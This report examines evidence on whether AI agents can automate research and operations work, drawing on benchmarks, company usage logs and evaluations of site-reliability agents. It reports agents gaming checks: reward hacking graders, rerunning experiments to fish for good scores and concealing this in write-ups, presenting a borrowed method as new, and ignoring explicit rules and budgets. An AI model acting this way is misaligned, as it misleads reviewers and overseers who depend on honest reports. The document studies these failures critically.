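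The working-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon. It is at least consistent with the earlier values, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September takes 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and errors in them cause errors in the horizon. If experts overestimate the length of every long task by half, a true horizon of 27 hours appears as 40.

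### When the agent cheats

An agent can pass without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key or altering the program that checks its work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs graded as successes were illegitimate.

The testers then have to decide how to count these runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 12-hour tasks, the grader passes 50 of them, and reviewers find that the agent cheated in 8 of those 50.

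| Treatment of the 8 runs | Success rate | 50% horizon, if cheating is equally common at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50% | 12 hours |
| Leave them out | 42 of 92, or 46% | About 10 hours |
| Count them as failures | 42% | About 8 hours |

Excluding runs in which the agent cheated makes some sense for estimating ability, because the agent might have managed the task honestly. But this assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did on its other attempts, and agents may be most likely to cheat on tasks they can't do. Cheating is clearly a failure when the question is whether to leave an agent alone overnight. If the agent stops the loss from jumping by changing how the program records it, the chart will look healthy in the morning even though the run is ruined.

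METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. This process is partly why an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs themselves should take only about a day. Reviewers can miss clever cheats, so the true rate of cheating is probably above 16%.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI systems will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out many that call for value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

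Several of these differences matter for the overnight run, because its computing time is expensive and a bad restart can destroy a checkpoint. An agent that tries five remedies in a test environment and keeps the one that works gets full marks, but on a real cluster the first four might have done more damage than the original fault. However, the run has a clear measure of success and needs little negotiation, so METR's tasks resemble it more closely than they do most office work.

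The tasks do measure whether an agent can carry a self-contained technical job through to a correct end, so Witkin's conclusion is too strong. But the caution about other kinds of work is well founded. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that agents did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR later found that performance was also substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR saw similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

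The gap also appears inside AI companies. With β at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

The November update includes two kinds of task that depend on judgement. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. METR's staff routinely design evaluations, and this could well be part of an automated researcher's job. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people.

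### Rediscovering a training method

A controlled test can also cover a whole research project, from the first idea to the final write-up. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one people recently published. The published technique for this round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is part of *post-training*, which refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text.

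The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat. They had to think up a technique, implement it, run the experiments, interpret the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then compared their gains over the existing method with SDPO's.

Only Sol improved on the key measures. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded out-of-scope improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

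Both agents nevertheless claimed an improvement. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores differ a little by chance, and reported good ones. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The agents' records show that both understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

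This matters for end-to-end automation because reviewers had to check every result by hand. An agent that came up with nothing and said so would have taken up much less of their time. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent, but the reviewers' workload is the same in each case.

Models released while Epoch AI was finishing the study had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't acknowledge this, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the published result, so they had trouble carrying out an idea they already had, and a shortage of ideas can't be the whole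 explanation.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI picked SDPO from the published successes, and most ideas that human researchers try never get that far. If a good researcher with 3,000 chip-hours had a one-in-ten chance of finding something as good, an equally able agent would fail this test nine times in ten. To separate the agents' weakness from the difficulty of the task, Epoch AI would need to give several human researchers the same budget and starting point, and to test more than one innovation.

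### Shadowing two unpublished papers

Another drawback of testing agents on published papers is that each new model may have read them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using two AI papers that had not yet come out. The researchers who wrote those papers supplied their main research questions, and agents tried to answer them. Each agent had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and no access to the original results. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

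The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They did all the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but the authors rejected both papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day, often based on poor or synthetic data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five days. A human researcher with a discouraging result from bad data would normally look for better data before abandoning the idea.

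The agents could request reviews of their drafts from an AI tool, and these reviews contained many of the objections that the study's authors made later. The agents received this criticism on the second or third day, but they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing course. Some of the authors see this as a lack of creativity, while others think the agents had committed to an early view and couldn't take in evidence against it.

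Both runs ended with less than half of the model-use budget spent and hours left before the deadline, even though the agents could see how much they had used and their instructions encouraged them to use the budget. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. The same fault would matter more in the overnight run, where an agent might ignore a limit on restarts.

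Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several of them are publicly known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, and that such a study leaves a lot to the researchers' discretion. They recruited collaborators with other views and recorded the disagreements. However, the logs show the unspent budgets and broken instructions, so those findings depend much less on opinion than the verdicts do.

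### A paper that passed peer review

A better-known result seems to suggest the opposite. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Its system, The AI Scientist, had produced the hypotheses, code, experiments, figures and text. One paper scored well enough to pass the first round of review. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand, so they never made a final decision on it.

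People built the system, gave it a broad topic that suited the workshop, and chose which of its finished papers to submit, but they did not edit the text. Each paper could count as end-to-end automation under the definitions used here, because choosing a topic is direction and choosing among finished papers is review. But we can't calculate a success rate from the result, because people did not submit the weaker papers.

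The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, a far higher share than the main conference. At that rate, it would accept two of three average papers on average, and at least one 97% of the time. One success in three is therefore below the human average, but three average papers would do no better about one time in five, so three submissions can't show much either way. The result shows that an AI system can produce an acceptable workshop paper from end to end. How often it can do so is unknown, as is the number of unusable papers a person would have to read to find the good one.

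Part of the difference from the shadow evaluations comes from who did the grading. Workshop reviewers spend a few hours at most on a paper and rarely rerun its experiments, whereas the shadow evaluations used authors who knew the subject better than almost anyone. A paper with the faults that Owen and Bye describe, such as hidden reruns and borrowed ideas presented as new, might well get past a reviewer who saw only the text.

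### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on work outside research. It covers 240 projects that professional freelancers had completed for clients, such as animations, building designs, games and data analyses. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client asked for. Human graders compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

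The best agent at launch completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Half of the 240 had taken the freelancer more than about eleven and a half hours. On METR's curve, GPT-5, one of the leading models that autumn, would succeed at about 26% of software tasks of that length. Most of the projects weren't software tasks, though, and many required the agent to look at a video or three-dimensional model and notice what was wrong. The agents also delivered corrupted files and incomplete work, which a client rejects however good the rest may be.

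Those agents are more than a year old, and newer ones should do better. The test design is still useful because a half-finished project earns no credit. As with the ten-step workflows described earlier, an agent that gets 90% of the parts right may complete only about a third of its projects. A client who needs a complete project will still have to hire someone to finish the work, and that person may have to check every part to find the bad one.

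### Why agents do better when a program can check the work

Training is part of the reason. AI companies have improved their models' coding and mathematics through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This works well when a program can score an attempt in seconds. Nobody can score the choice of a research direction that quickly, because judging it may take a year and experts may still disagree.

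A check also helps while the agent is working, because the agent can use it to find one good attempt among several failures. With a 20% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, an agent that can test its answers finds a correct one 89% of the time, compared with 20% if it has to pick an answer at random. Much of an agent's apparent skill on checkable tasks may come from the ability to keep trying. This ability is valuable in real work too, if the work has a comparable test and failed attempts use few resources and do little harm.

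Benchmark designers add to the difference by the tasks they choose. Naam points out that mechanically graded tests favour clear-cut problems, even within computer science. Such tests can therefore measure an agent's ability on checkable work fairly while overstating its ability on everything else.

The shadow evaluations show that feedback alone isn't enough. The agents' own reviewing tool identified problems in their work, but it couldn't confirm when they had fixed them, as a software test does when it passes. The agents also had to decide which criticisms were worth days of extra work. InnovationEval lies in between, because its agents had a number to improve, but they could raise it by chance, so an increase was weak evidence that they had discovered anything.

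By this standard, overnight monitoring is a favourable case for automation, because the agent can see within minutes whether the loss is falling again after a restart. Deciding whether an odd curve matters, or whether the experiment is still worth running, is more like open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues similarly expect quick progress where signals are verifiable, and they note that companies already use agents productively to make existing AI systems faster and cheaper. They doubt that this kind of progress will lead to automating AI research as a whole.

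### Whether the tests understate what agents can do

An agent consists of a model and a *harness* (or scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, stores its notes and controls when it is prompted again. A reader argued in a comment that the shadow evaluations tested the OpenClaw harness as much as the model. An agent's ability to keep to a budget, know when to stop exploring and judge when a paper is good enough may depend on the harness. A company that builds a harness for its own research, connects it to its internal tools and improves it every week could get much better results from the same model.

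This is a fair objection to treating the two rejections as evidence of a limit on the models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test improved harnesses. METR partly addresses it in its own work by trying several harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before choosing one, and by checking afterwards that the model had a large enough budget. But a few days of adjustment by outside testers is unlikely to match months of work by a company's own staff.

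The objection that budgets are too small is weaker for the shadow evaluations, because agents that finish with more than half of their money unspent would not obviously have done better with twice as much. In InnovationEval, the agents used some of their computing time on near-copies of failed experiments, though more time might have given them more chances to succeed by luck. The lack of internet access may have been a greater handicap, since human inventors can read the latest papers and ask colleagues, but with access the agents could have looked up SDPO.

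A better harness can also contain human work. If engineers write a rule that forces the agent to revisit its first choice on the third day, they have supplied some of the judgement that the test was meant to measure. The combined system may then do the research unaided, and a company could truthfully say so, but only about projects where that rule is good advice.

The simplest way to compare the effects of the model and the harness is to vary one at a time. Testers could give the same unpublished question to two models in each of two harnesses, run each combination several times, and have reviewers assess the papers without knowing which combination produced them. If changing the harness makes more difference than changing the model, earlier tests have understated what the models can do. Five runs of each combination would require 20 runs of six days each and 20 expert paper reviews for a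 single research question.

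## What records of real work inside AI companies show

Logs of real work have two advantages over controlled tests. The tasks come from people who needed the results, and the agents run in harnesses the company built for its own research. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, how to describe them and when to step in, so a success rate from the logs reflects those choices as well as the agent's ability.

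### How OpenAI scores its researchers' tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed records. In September, it analysed sessions in which members of its research organisation had used coding agents. It calls all of these people researchers, though some build infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most of their agent use.

An *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that sorts records into categories, looked for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

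Leaving out the uncertain tasks can change the success rate a lot. For example, if the classifier finds 200 of 1,000 tasks uncertain and reports 46% success on the other 800, the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 200 failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. The uncertain tasks probably include more open-ended work, so the published rates are weighted towards work with a clear result, as METR's are.

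The classifier can also misjudge the tasks it keeps. Suppose it marks 10% of failed tasks as successes and 5% of successful ones as failures. A true success rate of 15% would then be reported as 23%, and a true rate of 42% as 46%. Such errors make an agent look better at work it usually fails, and they hide part of any improvement. If the true rate rose from 15% to 42%, it would nearly triple, but the reported rate would only double.

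Errors in the time estimates can make success rates on long and short tasks look closer than they are. If a third of the tasks labelled as four to eight hours long really took two to four hours, and agents completed 46% of those, a reported rate of 35% for the longer band would mean a rate of just under 30% on the tasks that really took four to eight hours. A classifier that reads a whole session before estimating the length might also label a short task as long because the agent struggled with it for a long time, which would move failures into the longer bands.

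### Success rates from March to October

The September account gave success rates that included tasks completed with human help, and reported separately how often people intervened. On 18 November, OpenAI published estimates of success without any intervention.

| Human-time length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated methodology for this comparison, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, so the November figures don't continue the September series. In the table, the agents improved more on the longer tasks. On tasks of four to eight hours, they failed or needed help 6.7 times for every autonomous success in March and 1.9 times in October. On the shorter tasks, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 1.2.

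Job length also mattered less by the autumn. In March, the ratio of failures to successes was twice as high for jobs in the longer band as for those in the shorter one, but in October it was only about 60% higher. The agents may have become better at keeping a long job on course, researchers may have learned which long jobs suit an agent, or both. The table doesn't show which.

Even at the October rates, most of this work either involves a person or ends in a disappointing result. Eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of its research intern. An agent that completes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone will presumably complete a smaller share of three-day tasks, though the definition allows any amount of human direction.

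### Agent hours, and who has the ideas

The amount of work agents do has grown faster than their success rate. Before June, agents ran for less total time than staff worked, but by mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news story about the November report, puts the increase at 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

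An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which is a poor measure of how much work was done. Watching one training run from 7 p.m. to 9 a.m. could count as 1.75 agent-workdays, and time spent on failed attempts counts too. Spending is also a poor measure. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices in October, 62% more than in September, but switching to more expensive models can raise that figure without any additional work.

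OpenAI's research output grew much less than its agents' hours. The company tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On that index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and dates, so the 17% difference is only rough. It does suggest that the 11-fold rise in agent time hasn't produced a comparable rise in the pace of progress, though research that began in the autumn takes months to affect a released model.

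People still supply most of the direction. Very little of the text that agents produced between January and August was high-level planning. In November, OpenAI's specialists in post-training and safety said that people had come up with all the main ideas behind their part of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. These accounts rely on memory, and it is easy to forget who first proposed an idea during a long exchange with an agent, but they are consistent with the planning figures.

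### Success by kind of work

Autonomous success rates differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. These are the November report's rates for work between 1 August and 18 October.

| Kind of work | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
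| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for their users. Training and evaluation environments are simulated settings for training or testing a model. For broader phases of research, TechRadar reported 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Programming ranks at the bottom, which is surprising because agents do so well on programming benchmarks. Benchmark code is usually complete once it passes the tests, but code for serving a model also has to fit into a large existing system, run fast on particular chips and satisfy the engineers who maintain it. A flaw in a training environment may show up only when a model learns to exploit it. Both kinds of work can therefore need corrections after the code runs, and after a single correction the task no longer counts as an autonomous success.

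Technical questions are easier to finish because the agent only has to produce an answer that the researcher can use, without changing anything. The classifier may count a wrong answer as a success because the researcher believed it, but some evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier supports the 72% figure. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human support channel that the questions had moved to. Researchers would probably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had usually been bad.

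### Why watching a run succeeds more often than launching one

OpenAI's agents succeeded at monitoring runs more than twice as often as at launching them, likely partly because launching requires more things to be right at once. The agent must select the correct version of the code, the data, the model settings and the machines, and each choice has to fit the others. If there are twenty such choices and the agent gets each right 95% of the time, it launches 36% of runs correctly, close to the reported 35%. A monitoring agent mostly repeats one short check, and it can usually recover from a misreading at the next check.

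Many monitored runs may also be healthy. Suppose 70% are, and the agent correctly leaves 95% of those alone. It would then need to handle only 42% of the faulty runs correctly to reach 79% overall. Its success rate on real faults could therefore be not much better than the rate for launching. Readers can't tell unless OpenAI publishes the agent's success rate on runs that developed a fault and its rate of false alarms.

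The two kinds of work also differ in how visible their failures are. A run that doesn't start has obviously failed. If a monitoring agent overlooks a fault, the model may end up slightly worse without anyone tracing the damage back to that fault. The classifier may then record a success or an uncertain outcome, and either would raise the success rate for monitoring.

Launching an experiment also depends more on the researcher's intentions than monitoring one does. Two learning rates can both be reasonable, and only the researcher knows which one the experiment is meant to test. If she left it out of the request, she has to step in, and the task no longer counts as autonomous. For monitoring, a description of a healthy run covers most of what the agent needs to know.

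Permissions may explain another part of the difference. Starting a large run ties up expensive chips, so a company has good reason to require a person's approval, whereas an agent can read a log without asking anyone. If OpenAI counts approval as an intervention, this requirement would lower the rate for launching runs even when the agent made no mistakes.

On 20 July, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used and then restored it with significant additional restrictions. On 7 August it moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments. The success rates by kind of work start on 1 August, while teams were still adapting to some of these changes. Agents launching runs in those weeks may have faced unfamiliar rules and blocked connections that hardly affected agents reading logs. The success rate for launching runs could therefore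 rise fairly quickly once the environment is stable, even without a better model.

If success at watching and success at launching were independent, the two rates imply that an agent would manage both on 28% of nights in the overnight run. The figure could range from roughly 14% to 35%, depending on how the failures overlap. It could well be higher, because a restart should be easier than a first launch, since the settings already exist and the agent only has to choose a checkpoint and leave out the broken machine.

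### How delegation distorts the record

Researchers who delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to do well raise its success rate, as in the earlier example of the 40 routine faults. A change in which tasks they delegate can also raise the rate, even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks researchers give it, and the rest are serving code, its overall rate rises from 30% to 47%.

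Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, use of agents increased in every category of research work, but OpenAI highlighted notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two categories with the highest success rates in the November table. OpenAI measured that growth by the amount of text the agents produced, which may not match the number of tasks. The length bands remove only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall in the same band.

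As agents improve, researchers also start giving them harder work, which has the opposite effect. In this invented example, the agent gets much better at both kinds of task:

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 45 of 90 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 46% |
| Autumn | 35 of 50 (70%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 46% |

The overall rate stays the same because hard tasks have grown from a tenth of the total to half. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone. OpenAI's impression in September was that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would mean the rise understates the agents' progress.

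Some tasks fail because of the request. A researcher may ask for a bug fix without saying which behaviour she wants, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. If one task in ten had no achievable result, an agent that completed 46% of all tasks would have completed 51% of the feasible ones. A skilled person wouldn't complete every task either, and the gap between the agent and that person can't be measured without a human success rate on the same requests. But a person would often notice that a request was ambiguous and ask about it, so some of those failures are still due to the agent.

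Researchers can also split a job before they delegate it. Suppose a researcher divides a ten-hour project into four pieces of two and a half hours each, and the agent completes three of them. The log then has three successes out of four in the two-to-four-hour band and no failures in any longer band, although the project isn't finished and the researcher planned how its parts fit together.

Interventions are similarly ambiguous. A researcher may correct an agent that was about to notice its own mistake, or change her mind halfway through and send new instructions. The task then doesn't count as an autonomous success, even if the agent would have finished it on its own. Measured autonomy may therefore be lower when people watch their agents more closely.

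Heavy users could also pull the average away from what most researchers experience. At public prices, researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day in October, almost ten times the median. In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, ten run 16 tasks a day each with a 60% success rate, and the other 90 run two each with a 30% success rate. If every task counts equally, the company's success rate is 44%, even though 90 of the researchers see 30%. OpenAI requires at least 50 users for each data point, which prevents a handful of people from supplying all the data but doesn't give each person equal weight.

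Random assignment would normally deal with these problems, but people who rely on AI may refuse it. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), a 2025 trial found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, although they thought it was speeding them up. METR began a new experiment to see how this was changing but couldn't complete it, partly because developers were no longer willing to work without AI in the comparison group. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, a trial of the others will understate the benefit.

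An AI company has an easier option that doesn't require taking agents away from anyone. It could draw a random sample of the tasks that researchers kept for themselves and let agents attempt them in a copy of the project, where errors do no harm. The difference between the agents' success rate on these tasks and their rate on delegated tasks would show how much of the latter comes from careful delegation. To compare months, the company could apply each month's success rates to the same mix of tasks.

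### Google DeepMind's chart

When Google DeepMind released its model Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart similar to OpenAI's, showing how often AI completed real tasks of different lengths inside the company. Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, which is in the same range as his estimate for OpenAI. The agreement matters because the two companies have different models and staff, and both find that AI works dependably without help only on quite short tasks.

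The chart covers a single period, so it does not show how fast agents are improving. It also cannot show which company has the better agents, because the same agent would score lower at Google than at OpenAI if Google's staff delegate vaguer requests or its graders are stricter.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published success rates of this kind. The most detailed outside evidence about its research comes from METR's November assessment of whether the company's models are improving faster than before, and how much of that is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI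 use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. The documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7 without them, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

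The interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks is about twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

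The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement on everything else. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. But the estimate covers the past year, and the current pace could be higher if automation is still spreading.

### Faster research through assistance

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so both findings can be partly right. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure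 because it requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate of the effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company.

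If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research labour, as in the rough model used earlier, twelve times the labour would raise the pace about 3.5 times, which is above METR's whole interval. A 1.9-fold increase in pace would require only 3.6 times the labour. Timing explains some of the gap, because the poll describes the newest model, while the index covers a year in which people mostly had weaker ones. The rest could come from overestimation, or from bottlenecks, such as limited computing power, that get worse when everyone writes code faster.

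Most importantly for end-to-end automation, staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. This fits Anthropic's automation index, which placed none of the measured work at the fully autonomous level. The company's research could therefore have doubled in pace while people still took part in most workflows. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to internal documents about such contributions, but the public findings don't include a success rate or a list of workflows that run without people.

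### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR, much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have argued for a different interpretation.

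Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding, say, the share of overnight runs that needed a person, since a competitor would learn very little from that figure about how to build a better model.

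The redactions matter because the measured pace is close to Anthropic's safety threshold of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it can't settle the question. The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration, for which the public evidence is thinnest. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, which had also seen a private version of the risk report, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI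 development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish has promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

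## Monitoring systems and reviewing literature outside AI companies

AI companies choose what to publish about their own agents, as Anthropic's redactions show. Many other organisations have similar work they could give to agents, and researchers have publicly tested agents on it. This work includes dealing with websites that break at night, checking alarms from security software, and reading thousands of abstracts to find the few relevant medical studies.

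### From the alarm to the repair

Large online services employ *site reliability engineers* to keep their software running. When an incident occurs, these engineers follow much the same steps as in the overnight training run: they notice the problem, trace it to a cause, repair it and confirm that the service has recovered. AIOpsLab, a testing framework from Microsoft Research, has separate tasks for detecting a fault, locating it, finding its root cause and repairing it. *RIVA* (2026) used AIOpsLab to evaluate its own agent.

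Separate scores for each step don't show how often an agent handles a whole incident. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on 90 incidents in live systems. Each agent had to submit a diagnosis, which a language model graded, and then repair the fault, which a program checked. The best performer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed 73% of the incidents and repaired 76%, but did both in only 61%.

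About a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some remedies, such as restarting a service, work for many different causes, and an agent that sees a failure persist can try something else. Such a repair is enough for users who only want the service back, but the engineer would read a false account of the incident the next morning, and the real cause might return.

Unfamiliar faults were harder. Claude Code got both parts right 61% of the time on the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, but only 28% of the time on 13 new ones, which included failing hardware and self-sustaining overloads. In one new problem, which resembles the broken machine in the overnight run, a disk gave intermittent read errors, and the agents blamed the application without checking the disk. The 28% figure is uncertain because it comes from 39 runs, and the same agent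 scored 49% on these problems when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should have made them harder.

Scores for diagnosis alone depend heavily on how answers are marked. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability incidents in IBM's original benchmark. A later version, *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), tests only whether agents can identify an incident's causes, and Claude Opus 4.7 led it in May with 47%. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that incident. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so naming the single true cause along with one knock-on symptom earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 may therefore have found every true cause in more than 47% of the incidents, and its score can't be compared with the earlier 11.4% to measure progress, because that figure counted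 incidents resolved.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes OpenRCA, a set of 335 labelled failures in recorded data. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compared agents on faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up an online service. Three general-purpose agents found the cause 78% to 80% of the time, while the specialised agent released with OpenRCA found it 47% of the time.

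According to *DataTrace* (2026), the developers of OpenRCA 2.0 found that many correct identifications were not grounded in the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) grades the evidence as well as the answer in 754 recorded cases. Agents' reported accuracy on it is 76%, but they gathered the full evidence in only 38% of cases.

### Why a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a repair

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured the gap between diagnosis and repair on 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. The strongest models, which could look up reference material, named the faulty service in 91% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 37% to 60%. Even when a method identified the right service and type of fault, it picked an invalid action at least 39.5% of the time. A typical error was to restart a service that couldn't find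 other services on the network, which doesn't fix the faulty address lookup.

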